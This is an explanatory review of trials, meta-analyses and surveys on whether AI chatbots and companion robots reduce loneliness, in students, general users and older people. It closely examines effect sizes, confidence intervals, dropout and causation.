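People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who gave it up for a day. The confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 would move someone from 50th to about 46th in a line of 100 people ordered from least to most lonely. At the two ends of the interval, the same person would hardly move at all or would move to about 42nd.

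Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The difference was now −0.16 standard deviations (interval about −0.30 to −0.03), which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. This suggests the difference lasted, but not that it grew, because the two surveys' intervals overlap almost entirely and fewer people answered the later one.

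Participants who went without AI for two weeks reported more social support (0.10 standard deviations) and met people in person more often (0.18), perhaps because they asked other people for help when they couldn't ask ChatGPT. Some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking up ideas with colleagues. In their written answers, 42% said that their social interactions had improved, about as many noticed little or no change, and 9% described them as worse or mixed. The time they spent working did not change significantly.

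Zhao and colleagues estimated that loneliness fell partly because people spent more time with others and were more satisfied with that time. This estimate is less secure than the fall itself because how much people socialised was not randomly assigned, and neither was feeling heard in the short experiments. The people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longest gained the most from stopping, rather than those who used it most each day. This fits the explanation poorly, because the heaviest daily users should have gained the most if AI displaces human contact. The researchers suggest that AI had become a bigger part of the longest-standing users' routines.

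Participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more connected to people, and answer that way. Those in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the others could earn $5.71. But if money or a wish to please had made people's answers more positive, their reported mood and general well-being would probably have improved too, and neither changed significantly.

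The follow-up raises some concern about self-reports. The two-week group reported much less current AI use than the other group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent or messages sent. Perhaps the records were too variable to show a real difference, or perhaps people reported the change they thought the trial should have produced, which they could also have done when reporting loneliness.

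Dropouts are another problem. In the two-week group, 86% finished the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the least lonely people in the one-day group were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would make two weeks without AI look better than it was. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for dropouts, but such adjustments only work for differences they had measured. They had also planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 is much smaller, and a trial of this size could easily have failed to detect it. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation, but that is not an obvious reason for a result unfavourable to ChatGPT.

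### Why these results look worse than those of the short experiments

| Trial | People | Weeks | What the groups did | Loneliness, or the nearest measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 | Texted a peer or a chatbot, or kept a journal | Fell 9% with a peer and 2% with a chatbot or journal | Peers had met in person |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 | Used Replika or played word games | No significant difference | Too small to detect a modest effect |
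| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 | Used a well-being app or waited for it | Fell slightly faster with the app | Comparison group had nothing to do |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 | Used ChatGPT by text or voice, on different topics | 0.03 to 0.04 lower with voice than with text | No group without AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 | Talked to a warm or cold AI | Social health 0.04 SD higher with a warm AI (−0.02 to 0.10) | No randomised group without regular AI use |
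| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults | 3 | Talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower with sycophantic than with neutral AI | Satisfaction not compared with the no-AI group |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 | Gave up AI for 14 days or one | 0.10 SD lower after 14 days | People knew their group, and more of the one-day group dropped out |

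(SD stands for standard deviations.)

A chatbot made people less lonely after 15 minutes in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, but Sam and Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness after two or three weeks. The results probably differ mostly because the researchers asked at different times. Two trials found a short-term benefit and a longer-term null result in the same people. Sam eased students' bad moods but did not make them less lonely, and the warm versions of Llama lifted people's mood but did not improve their social health. De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment also fits this explanation, because people felt better after each chat but the relief did not build up from day to day.

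Depression and anxiety may follow a similar pattern. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support in which these symptoms improved in the short term, with no significant long-term effect. However, most of the trials followed people for no more than eight weeks.

The choice of comparison condition only partly explains why chatbots did better in the short experiments than in the longer trials. Some of the short experiments had flattering results because they compared the chatbot with sitting and doing nothing, which made people lonelier. But De Freitas and colleagues also found that a companion beat journaling after one session, while Sam did no better than a journal after two weeks. The journaling tasks were similar, though not identical. The human partners differed more, since participants were unlikely to meet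 a stranger from a 15-minute online chat again but might see a fellow student at the next lecture.

Novelty probably also explains some of the gap. People found the warm versions of Llama most appealing at first, and a single session captures only that first impression. But the relief people felt after each chat with Jessie, the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' study, stayed fairly steady from the second day to the seventh. Novelty may therefore explain part of an agent's appeal but not all of the comfort it gives.

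The models in these trials are also old. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, and both ChatGPT trials that gave people an AI used versions of GPT-4o. A current model would hold a better conversation and might give more relief. But Sam already wrote more empathetically than the human partners, so a lack of empathy is not the most likely reason it failed.

Neither the short nor the long studies focused on people who badly needed company. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, often with friends, partners or colleagues to talk to. The researchers also told them how often to chat. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues reported that the loneliest people benefited most from a single chat, so a chatbot might do more over several weeks for people with very little human contact. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on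 the trial with Sam, told UBC News that students have many chances to meet people, and that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

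## Trials and surveys with older people

Companies, researchers and governments propose artificial company for older people more often than for anyone else. Bennett notes that younger people in Britain and the United States are now lonelier, but older people's losses are often harder to reverse. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, point to bereavement, declining health and reduced income, all of which leave fewer chances to meet people. A widow of 85 who can no longer manage the stairs may find it harder to make friends than a lonely student would, and she has less human contact for an agent to displace.

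Care homes are another target. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) reports that loneliness affects up to 42% of long-term care residents, even though they have other people around them all day.

The products include the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with or without a screen; ElliQ, a tablet with a swivelling, lamp-like head; and Hyodol, a Korean stuffed doll with a voice assistant inside. There are also robotic seals, cats and dogs that respond to people but don't talk. In South Korea, where the share of older people living alone rose from 16% in 2000 to 22.1% in 2024, many local governments hand out companion robots. The newspaper Dawn reports that the users it describes called their robots "human" or "family", never a machine or a doll.

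### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses from the first half of 2026, which each average the results of several studies, seem to disagree about whether these products reduce loneliness. Satake and colleagues found a mild to moderate improvement, while Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found no significant effect.

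| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed | 17, of several designs | 8 randomised trials |
| Studies in the loneliness average | 10 | 3, with 190 people |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | People with and without the intervention |
| People with dementia | Excluded | Included |
| Average fall in loneliness, in standard deviations | 0.35 | 0.67 |
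| 95% confidence interval | Fall of 0.18 to fall of 0.52 | Fall of 2.57 to rise of 1.23 |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 47% | 89% |

Satake and colleagues' estimate is much more precise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent. Too few studies had a usable comparison group, so Satake and colleagues measured how far people's scores fell from their starting point. That fall includes the effect of researchers' visits and the improvement people often report without any agent, as De Freitas and colleagues' comparison group did. The studies were small, with a median of 18 people receiving an agent.

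The four robot studies in this average showed a larger improvement (0.48, interval 0.02 to 0.94) than the six studies of speakers, chatbots and screen characters (0.27, interval 0.17 to 0.37). Satake and colleagues suggest that gaze and movement make a robot feel more like a companion, which fits what Chinese drivers said about the robot on their dashboard. But the difference of 0.21 has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so a body might help a lot or not at all. The products also differed in other ways, since some robots sang, danced or led memory exercises.

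None of the ten studies used a large language model. The only study in the review that did used ChatGPT, and it was left out of the ten because it did not report the necessary averages.

### What an interval from −2.57 to 1.23 means

Gou and colleagues report a Hedges' g of −0.67. This is a standardised effect size corrected for small samples, and a negative value here means that people with the intervention ended up less lonely. Taken alone, this estimate would be a medium to large benefit, about twice Satake and colleagues' figure. However, the interval around it runs from a larger improvement than almost any psychological treatment achieves to serious harm. There is no good reason to believe either extreme, but there is too little data to rule them out.

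The interval is this wide partly because there are only three trials. It extends on either side of the average by the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, times a number that depends on the method. Gou and colleagues used a cautious method that allows for the difficulty of judging variation between trials from only a few. For three trials the multiplier is 4.30, and the standard error is about 0.44, which gives −0.67 ± 1.90. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would have given an interval from about −1.5 to 0.2, which still includes zero but suggests a benefit much more strongly.

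The other reason is heterogeneity. I² estimates how much of the variation between trials' results reflects real differences between the trials instead of chance. At 89%, nearly all of it does, and the trials were indeed very different:

- In Taiwan, 118 people with mild dementia attended weekly half-hour group sessions with the robotic seal PARO for six weeks.
- In British care homes, 33 residents took part in a two-week trial of the humanoid robot Pepper.
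- In the United States, 50 people with chronic pain who lived alone followed voice-assistant routines twice a day for 12 weeks.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that both groups in the American trial used a voice assistant, one with an enhanced routine. That trial therefore compared two routines, while the other two trials tested having a robot at all. Because the trials made different comparisons, an average of their results would not describe any of them.

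"No significant effect" means only that the data are compatible with no effect. Gou and colleagues' interval also contains −0.35, the improvement that Satake and colleagues found, so the two meta-analyses don't contradict each other. Significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Gou and colleagues found a smaller average improvement in depression (−0.25), but it was significant because seven trials with similar results produced a narrower interval, from −0.48 to −0.02.

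Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of the loneliness evidence as low, yet they suggest reasons why agents may fail to relieve loneliness in later life, such as a lack of reciprocity. Those reasons may be right, but the trials haven't established that agents fail to relieve loneliness. The researchers also take some reassurance from the result staying non-significant whichever trial they removed. But with only two trials left, the multiplier for the 95% confidence interval rises to 12.7, so almost any result would be non-significant.

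### Voice assistants and robots at home

The best-known study of the Amazon Echo, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), is an example of the small studies behind these averages. Its 34 participants, aged 50 to 98, lived alone in independent living facilities and received Echos. For 12 weeks, they followed a daily routine of at least half an hour that included greeting the device, asking for jokes and riddles, meditating, playing music and calling people they knew.

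Their average answer on the four-point UCLA scale fell from 1.85 to 1.65. This is a third of a standard deviation, almost the same as Satake and colleagues' average. The paper also gives an average fall of 0.27, which doesn't match those two figures. The study had no group without a device, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the Echo. Participants were also not very lonely to begin with.

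Jones and colleagues compared two versions of the device and found a median fall of 0.45 with a screen and 0.15 without one. They explain the difference with a theory that people learn better when they both see and hear information. A simpler explanation is that people with a screen could see their relatives during calls. Each facility also used only one version, so the gap may partly reflect differences between facilities.

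*Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of 16 people aged 75 or older, looked at anthropomorphism as a possible explanation. Satake and colleagues report that its lonelier participants were more likely to greet the Echo as they would a person, and that those who did so became less lonely afterwards. In a much larger sample, Guingrich and Graziano found almost no link between loneliness and seeing Replika as humanlike, so the pattern may not be general.

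*Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared two groups of 30 older South Koreans living alone, one of which had care robots for two months. Zhang and Qin report that changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression differed significantly between the groups. In interviews, participants credited the robot's presence and companionship, the return of a daily routine, and more confidence in managing by themselves. They give no effect sizes and do not say whether the robots were assigned at random, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

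Other results in their review are mixed. In a study of 291 people living alone, frequent users of a smart speaker became less lonely over two months, though people who already feel better may talk to a speaker more. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people, a dementia-prevention chatbot had no significant effect on isolation. A robot running on GPT-4o replied faster and more naturally after its designers refined it with older users, but ratings of its companionship barely changed. Better conversation may therefore not be enough to make a robot a better companion, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

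ElliQ has far more users than most research robots, but the evidence for it is weaker. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report no randomised trial and call for one. Some of them work for Intuition Robotics, which makes the robot. Their main evidence is a survey sent to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who replied, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 56% that it helped them connect to other people.

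People who replied had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of those who didn't reply felt less lonely, the share of users who did would drop from 80% to about 50%, still a large share. ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself. Heyselaar found no sign that people are more polite to a plain desktop computer when it asks them to rate it, but they are probably more likely to be polite to a robot that has chatted with them for months.

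Broadbent and colleagues also repeat a claim by New York State's Office for the Aging of a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This probably means that 95% of users said they felt less lonely, possibly only slightly, rather than that loneliness almost vanished.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Dogs Ease Loneliness* reports that average depression scores fell from 7.34 to 2.74 among older people who received robot dogs from a South Korean province, and that 32 of 33 people at risk of depression recovered. Before-and-after scores can't show how much of this improvement would have happened without the dogs.

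### Help that comes through people

In a randomised trial in and around Tokyo, a talking robot reduced loneliness, but humans wrote much of what it said. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people who lived alone and felt lonely. Half received BOCCO emo, a small robot, for four weeks. When they spoke to it, trained operators listened and wrote a sympathetic reply, which the robot read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. Only the reminders, quizzes, and morning and evening greetings were automatic.

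Loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the comparison group. The difference of 3.1 points (interval 0.4 to 5.9) is about 0.28 standard deviations. The small fall in the comparison group slightly strengthens the case for before-and-after studies, since it suggests that the passage of time didn't cause most of the improvement in the robot group. But the comparison group received no service, so the trial can't separate the robot's effect from the effect of the attention that came with it.

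Murayama and Takase think the result probably applies to automated robots, because people describe similar experiences with them. That is a weak reason, since in the trial with first-year students, only those who texted a human became significantly less lonely. One of the Tokyo participants, a 90-year-old woman, found talking to BOCCO reassuring because it was "similar to interpersonal communication", but she was communicating with a person whose messages the robot read aloud.

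Many of these studies have the same difficulty, because contact with other people could also explain a fall in loneliness. Jones's participants called friends and relatives as part of their routine, and ElliQ makes video calls. Lim (2023), in *Effects of a cognitive-based intervention program using social robot PIO*, studied a robot that people used in groups of up to ten at welfare centres, twice a week for six weeks. Anyone who lives alone might feel less lonely after 12 outings to a welfare centre, even without a robot. Even a device that works by itself usually arrives with a technician who sets it up, explains it and comes back when it breaks.

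A council that wants to replace visits with robots needs to know whether the benefit comes from the agent or from the human contact that accompanies it, because the visits may be what helps. The distinction hardly matters to a family choosing a present, since a screen that gets a man to call his niece has done him good. A trial could separate the two effects by giving one group a device that only makes calls, a second group an agent that can't make calls, and a third group both.

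In Tokyo, there was little sign that the robot displaced human contact. Participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives, and the robot changed this by 0.1. But the uncertainty interval runs from 7.6 fewer contacts to 7.8 more, so a loss of up to about a fifth remains possible, and four weeks is a short time for a decline to appear.

### Whether people with the least human contact benefit most

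If an agent makes up for missing company, it should most help the people who have the least company. Chen, Yang and Chang looked for this pattern in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey published in November 2026. They questioned 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used AI for company, to share feelings or for reassurance. Most of these 168 used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant.

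The researchers scored human connectedness from 0 to 30 by asking how many relatives and friends people saw, could confide in and could ask for help. They scored loneliness from 3 to 9 on the three-question scale, and adjusted for age, education, health, bereavement and other circumstances.

| Human connectedness | Loneliness without AI company | Loneliness with AI company | Difference (95% interval) |
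|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 (−1.93 to −1.29) |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 (−1.43 to −0.86) |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 (−1.04 to −0.31) |

People who used AI for company were less lonely at every level of human connectedness, and the gap was more than twice as large among those with few human ties as among those with many. This fits the idea that AI makes up for missing company, but the survey was done only once and people chose whether to use AI. At average connectedness, the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of BOCCO emo with humans writing its replies. An effect that large from a chatbot alone would be surprising, so some of the gap probably comes from other differences between users and non-users. Some users may also have counted the AI when asked whether they lacked companionship.

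In the table, people with few ties were much lonelier than people with many if they had no AI company, but almost equally lonely if they did. If loneliness signals that someone needs more human contact, that signal may be weaker among the users who need it most. The survey does not show whether this is the case or whether their loneliness was really relieved. Among users, loneliness scores were 0.75 points higher for each additional point of emotional dependence on the AI, measured on a five-point scale, and it is unclear whether the loneliness or the dependence came first.

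Chen and colleagues recruited people through community health centres and activities, so the survey probably missed many who rarely leave home. The Tokyo participants all lived alone. Murayama and Takase (2026) re-examined these participants' results in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, after the comparison group had also received the robot. Loneliness fell by about 2 points more for each step down a three-step scale of social contact.

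This is only a hint, because the analysis didn't compare people with and without the robot. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. Loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points across all 67 people and by 3.7 in the group that had the robot first, so it must have fallen by about 1.5 in the group that waited. Yet in the statistical model, the estimated improvement was 3.2 points greater for the people who waited, other things being equal. Murayama and Takase call this difficult to explain.

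### People with dementia

Results from people without dementia may not apply to people who have it, or vice versa. A conversational agent requires its user to follow a conversation and remember how to start one, while a robotic cat only has to be stroked, though someone with a good memory may tire of it within a week. Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults* reports that earlier research found benefits from robotic pets in residential care, but that the benefits are less clear at home and for people without dementia.

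The four-week trial included 50 older people, 24 of them with dementia, and half received a robotic pet straight away. Caregivers reported on the participants' emotions, which is sensible when participants might struggle with a questionnaire. However, the caregivers could see who had a pet, and loneliness is harder to observe than outward signs of emotion such as smiling. Some people with dementia may also mistake the pet for a real animal, which is one reason critics say companion robots deceive their users.

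The meta-analyses do not show whether dementia changes the effect. In Gou and colleagues' average, the only trial devoted to people with dementia was also the only one that used PARO, so the effect of dementia cannot be separated from the effect of the robot. Satake and colleagues excluded studies of people with cognitive impairment, but they included Jones's Echo study, whose participants averaged 23.5 out of 30 on a memory and thinking test where scores below 26 usually count as a sign of possible impairment.

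### Building capabilities instead of supplying company

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, object to the aim of most of this research. They point out that many older people have plenty of friends and don't want an artificial one, and that studies that test only whether an agent relieves loneliness treat its users as recipients of comfort. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a resource by what it enables a person to do and be. A tablet that enables one person to do a great deal may be useless to someone who can't read the screen.

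On this view, a good agent would help someone understand a letter from the hospital, practise a difficult conversation or learn to join an online choir. Zhou and colleagues treat companionship as one of several benefits, and a narrower one. They also warn that people can lose capabilities if they let an agent remember and decide for them, or if they see less of other people because of it.

Their paper is conceptual and tests none of this. Gou and colleagues provide some indirect support. Depression improved in trials that focused on mental exercise (−0.40, interval −0.62 to −0.19) but not detectably in trials that focused on companionship (−0.07, interval −0.47 to 0.33). However, the two intervals overlap, and one of the mental-exercise programmes was computer training without a companion, so it offers little guidance on what a conversational agent should do.

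People who used BOCCO emo valued both its emotional support and its other uses. Murayama and Takase sorted their comments into 42 points, of which 17 concerned emotional support and 25 concerned daily routines, mental stimulation or contact with other people. An 84-year-old woman said that just having the robot around made her feel calm, which can reasonably count as a benefit even if she learned nothing from it.

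The two aims lead to different predictions about what happens when the agent is taken away. Someone who has learned to video-call her grandchildren can keep calling them on another device, but a person who mainly enjoyed the agent's company loses it the same day.

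## Studies that follow users for months

Most trials of conversational agents last only a few weeks. To study longer periods, researchers usually survey people who use chatbots as much or as little as they like, then survey the same people again months later.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four.

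In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. These included companionship and regular conversation, but also advice on life decisions, which people may want without being lonely. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

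Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. They also found that people who had increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

The first of these links is a warning about reverse causation, which means mistaking an effect for a cause. If loneliness sends people to chatbots, a single survey will find that users are lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots do nothing. Repeated surveys help because a cause has to come before its effect. Here is an invented example with four people, who rate their isolation from 1 to 7:

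| | Isolation in January | Chatbot use in January | Isolation in May | Chatbot use in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | Weekly | 5 | Weekly |
| Ben | 4 | Never | 4 | Never |
| Carla | 6 | Monthly | 6 | Weekly |
| Dev | 2 | Monthly | 2 | Monthly |

Ana and Ben were equally isolated in January, but only Ana used a chatbot, and by May she was more isolated than he was. That suggests use leads to isolation. Carla and Dev used chatbots equally often in January, but Carla was more isolated, and by May she was using hers more. That suggests isolation leads to use. The May answers alone would show that the two weekly users were the most isolated, but not whether use had led to isolation or isolation to use.

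With a large sample, researchers can make both comparisons in one statistical model. If they survey the same people several times, they can also compare each person's answers with that person's usual level, so that someone who is always lonely and always talks to chatbots doesn't count as evidence for either direction.

However, even the best model of this kind can't rule out other changes during the year as the cause. Suppose Ana's closest friend told her in January that she was moving abroad in March. Ana talked it over with a chatbot right away, and her isolation showed up in May. Her chatbot use came before her isolation but didn't cause it. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving, a breakup or becoming a parent, and found that these were not followed by more chatbot use. This makes such explanations less likely, but the questions were about participants' own lives,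 so a friend's move wouldn't have counted.

The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness is also weaker than the evidence that loneliness increases chatbot use. On the broader measure, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use later, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's general sense of connection is too stable for a chatbot to change much in a few months. That is plausible, since scores on full loneliness scales change slowly. But the link with isolation could also be a chance finding, because a single question gives noisier answers than a longer scale and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

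If loneliness and chatbot use each strongly increased the other, one might also expect use to rise over time. On average, participants' social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year, although some people may still have been in this cycle while others lost interest.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners, mentors or therapists. The team, led from Stanford University, surveyed 1,131 American users once and collected chat histories from 237 of them. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

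Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chat histories, 80% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support and 68% involved romantic or intimate role-play. Some of this is storytelling, as the researchers acknowledge, so a user whose character asks for comfort may not need any.

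People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in social network size. They also confided slightly more in the chatbots (a coefficient of 0.10) but did not use them more intensively.

People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by about half a standard deviation (0.48, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The well-being score averages six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The gap was wider by 0.31 for each standard deviation of more intensive use, and by 0.38 for each standard deviation of confiding more in the chatbots.

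Yet intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. This may partly reflect how the researchers measured intensity. Their scale includes both time spent and whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots, and confident, contented people might be more likely to say they are.

Stanford (2026) announced that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether they felt lonelier afterward. They may have confided in a chatbot because they already felt miserable. Folk and Dunn's results make this explanation more likely, since they found on both of their measures that loneliness came before chatbot use.

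### A year later on the same platform

Zhang and colleagues then surveyed Character.AI users twice. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, an average of 12 months later. By then, 108 of them had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used them intensively at first were more likely to continue, and later used them more for companionship (0.32) and confided in them more (0.28). Apparently, people who start using chatbots for other reasons can come to use them for companionship.

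Intensive use at the time of the second survey was associated with lower well-being (−0.08, interval −0.14 to −0.01). Intensive use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use (−0.03, interval −0.13 to 0.06). But intensive users tended to remain intensive users (0.42), so the researchers multiplied that figure by −0.08 to get an indirect effect of −0.03. The indirect effects of companionship, as judged from people's descriptions of their chatbots, and of confiding were both −0.02.

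The researchers calculated another indirect effect to test displacement. More intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and well-being was 0.14 higher for each additional standard deviation of such contact. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about −0.02, and the results for companionship and confiding were the same.

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.03 points on the seven-point well-being scale, far too small for anyone to notice. The real effect may be larger, because the measures were crude. For example, participants reported their time with other people by choosing one of six ranges, the highest being "more than 3 hours per day". Small effects could also add up over many years, but a study with two surveys can't show whether they do.

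A more serious problem is that the researchers measured contact with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being, so they could not tell whether users saw less of other people than a year earlier, which is what displacement means. Low mood could produce the same results, since someone who feels low may cancel plans with friends and spend the evening with a chatbot instead. Adjusting for earlier well-being only partly solves this, because the researchers did so when they predicted later well-being but not when they predicted contact. Some of the −0.17 could therefore come from people who were already unhappy a year before.

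To check whether the timing mattered, the researchers simulated how much people used chatbots between the surveys by blending their first and second answers. Higher use was still associated with lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave the first answer more weight. We would expect this if unhappiness leads to chatbot use, but also if chatbots have a harmful effect that fades quickly. Blending two answers can't show how much people actually used chatbots between the surveys. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence that AI can displace human contact, because they chose at random who gave up AI for two weeks.

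The other worry is that 63% of people did not return. The researchers could not invite about 700 of these 743 people because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. This is less worrying than if hundreds of people had left for reasons related to chatbots, but those who returned had still started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not, and were more often single.

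If many happy heavy users dropped out, the study would make heavy use look worse than it is. Such people probably exist, because intensive use went with higher well-being in the first Stanford paper. The dropouts also make it misleading to compare average scores between the two surveys. The average sense of belonging was 4.50 out of 7 in the first survey and 3.82 a year later, but the first figure includes everyone who later dropped out.

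The researchers used a standard correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The estimate relies partly on how many tasks people had previously completed on Prolific. The correction assumes that this number affects whether people return but has no separate link with their chatbot use or well-being. That assumption is debatable, because people who complete thousands of paid surveys may also spend more time alone at a computer.

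When the researchers left out the people who had quit, the link between intensive use and lower well-being was slightly stronger among the remaining 331 (−0.12, interval −0.21 to −0.04), so the people who quit do not explain the result.

### What people wanted from AI a year before they had problems

Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how long they spend with it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 American adults in August 2024 about their motives for using AI. The motives were escape from stress or responsibility, social contact, entertainment, and practical purposes such as learning. A year later, the researchers asked about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

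All four motives predicted problematic use. On a scale from 1 to 5, problematic use was 0.33 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the social motive, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical purposes. These numbers are hard to compare because almost half the participants had the lowest possible score for the social motive, while over a third had the highest possible score for the practical one. When the researchers put all four motives into one model, none stood out.

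The researchers think the risk is that people drift towards emotional use, even if they start with practical aims. A year later, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for much more of the link between motives and problematic use than frequency of use did. But the researchers asked about these purposes only at the end, so they did not observe any drift. The scale for problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings, so this overlap probably explains some of the link.

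Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03, with an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.21). But at the end, people with more problematic use were lonelier (a correlation of 0.29). Problematic use may have made them lonelier, or a bad year may have caused both. The second explanation is plausible because 25 of the 114 people reported a mental-health condition at the end that they had not reported at the start.

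Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, and those who dropped out had been more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition than those who stayed. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with severe problems. It also did not measure problematic use earlier, so some of the problems may have existed before the researchers asked about motives.

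The participants had taken part in an earlier experiment, which allows a rare long-term comparison between assigned groups. In the summer of 2024, one group had to talk to an AI about personal and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while the other used AI as usual. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. The group assigned the conversations was somewhat lonelier, but with so many comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. With groups of 69 and 45 people, the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the comparison could have missed a small or moderate lasting effect.

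### Whether isolated people bear the risk

Average effects close to zero could hide benefits for some people and harm to others. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, argue that we should expect this in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) quotes Zhang Qiyang as saying that whether companions are beneficial or harmful is the wrong question. On this view, it is better to ask who benefits, who bears the risks and why.

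As SmarterArticles presents the argument, people with plenty of friends can use an AI companion to practise for conversations with them. People without friends have no such conversations to practise for, so the companion becomes a replacement. It may relieve enough of their loneliness to make the problem less visible, while the company that runs it earns money only as long as the relationship continues. Well-connected people would then benefit, while those who most need human support would be the most exposed to harm.

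Some evidence supports the first half of this. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment, also by Dunn's group, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go through with it than those who talked to the AI about something irrelevant. This benefits people who have someone to talk to, although the account doesn't cover whether well-connected participants gained more.

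Both Folk and Dunn and the first Character.AI survey found that isolated people are also more likely to turn to chatbots for company. Even if companions harmed everyone equally, this could widen the gap in well-being between isolated people and others, though the survey suggests the effect would be tiny. People whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were 3 percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them this way had well-being 0.48 standard deviations lower. Even if companionship use caused that whole difference, it would explain a drop in average well-being of only about 0.01 standard deviations among people with the smaller networks. Confiding in chatbots would add something to this, since people with small networks also confided more.

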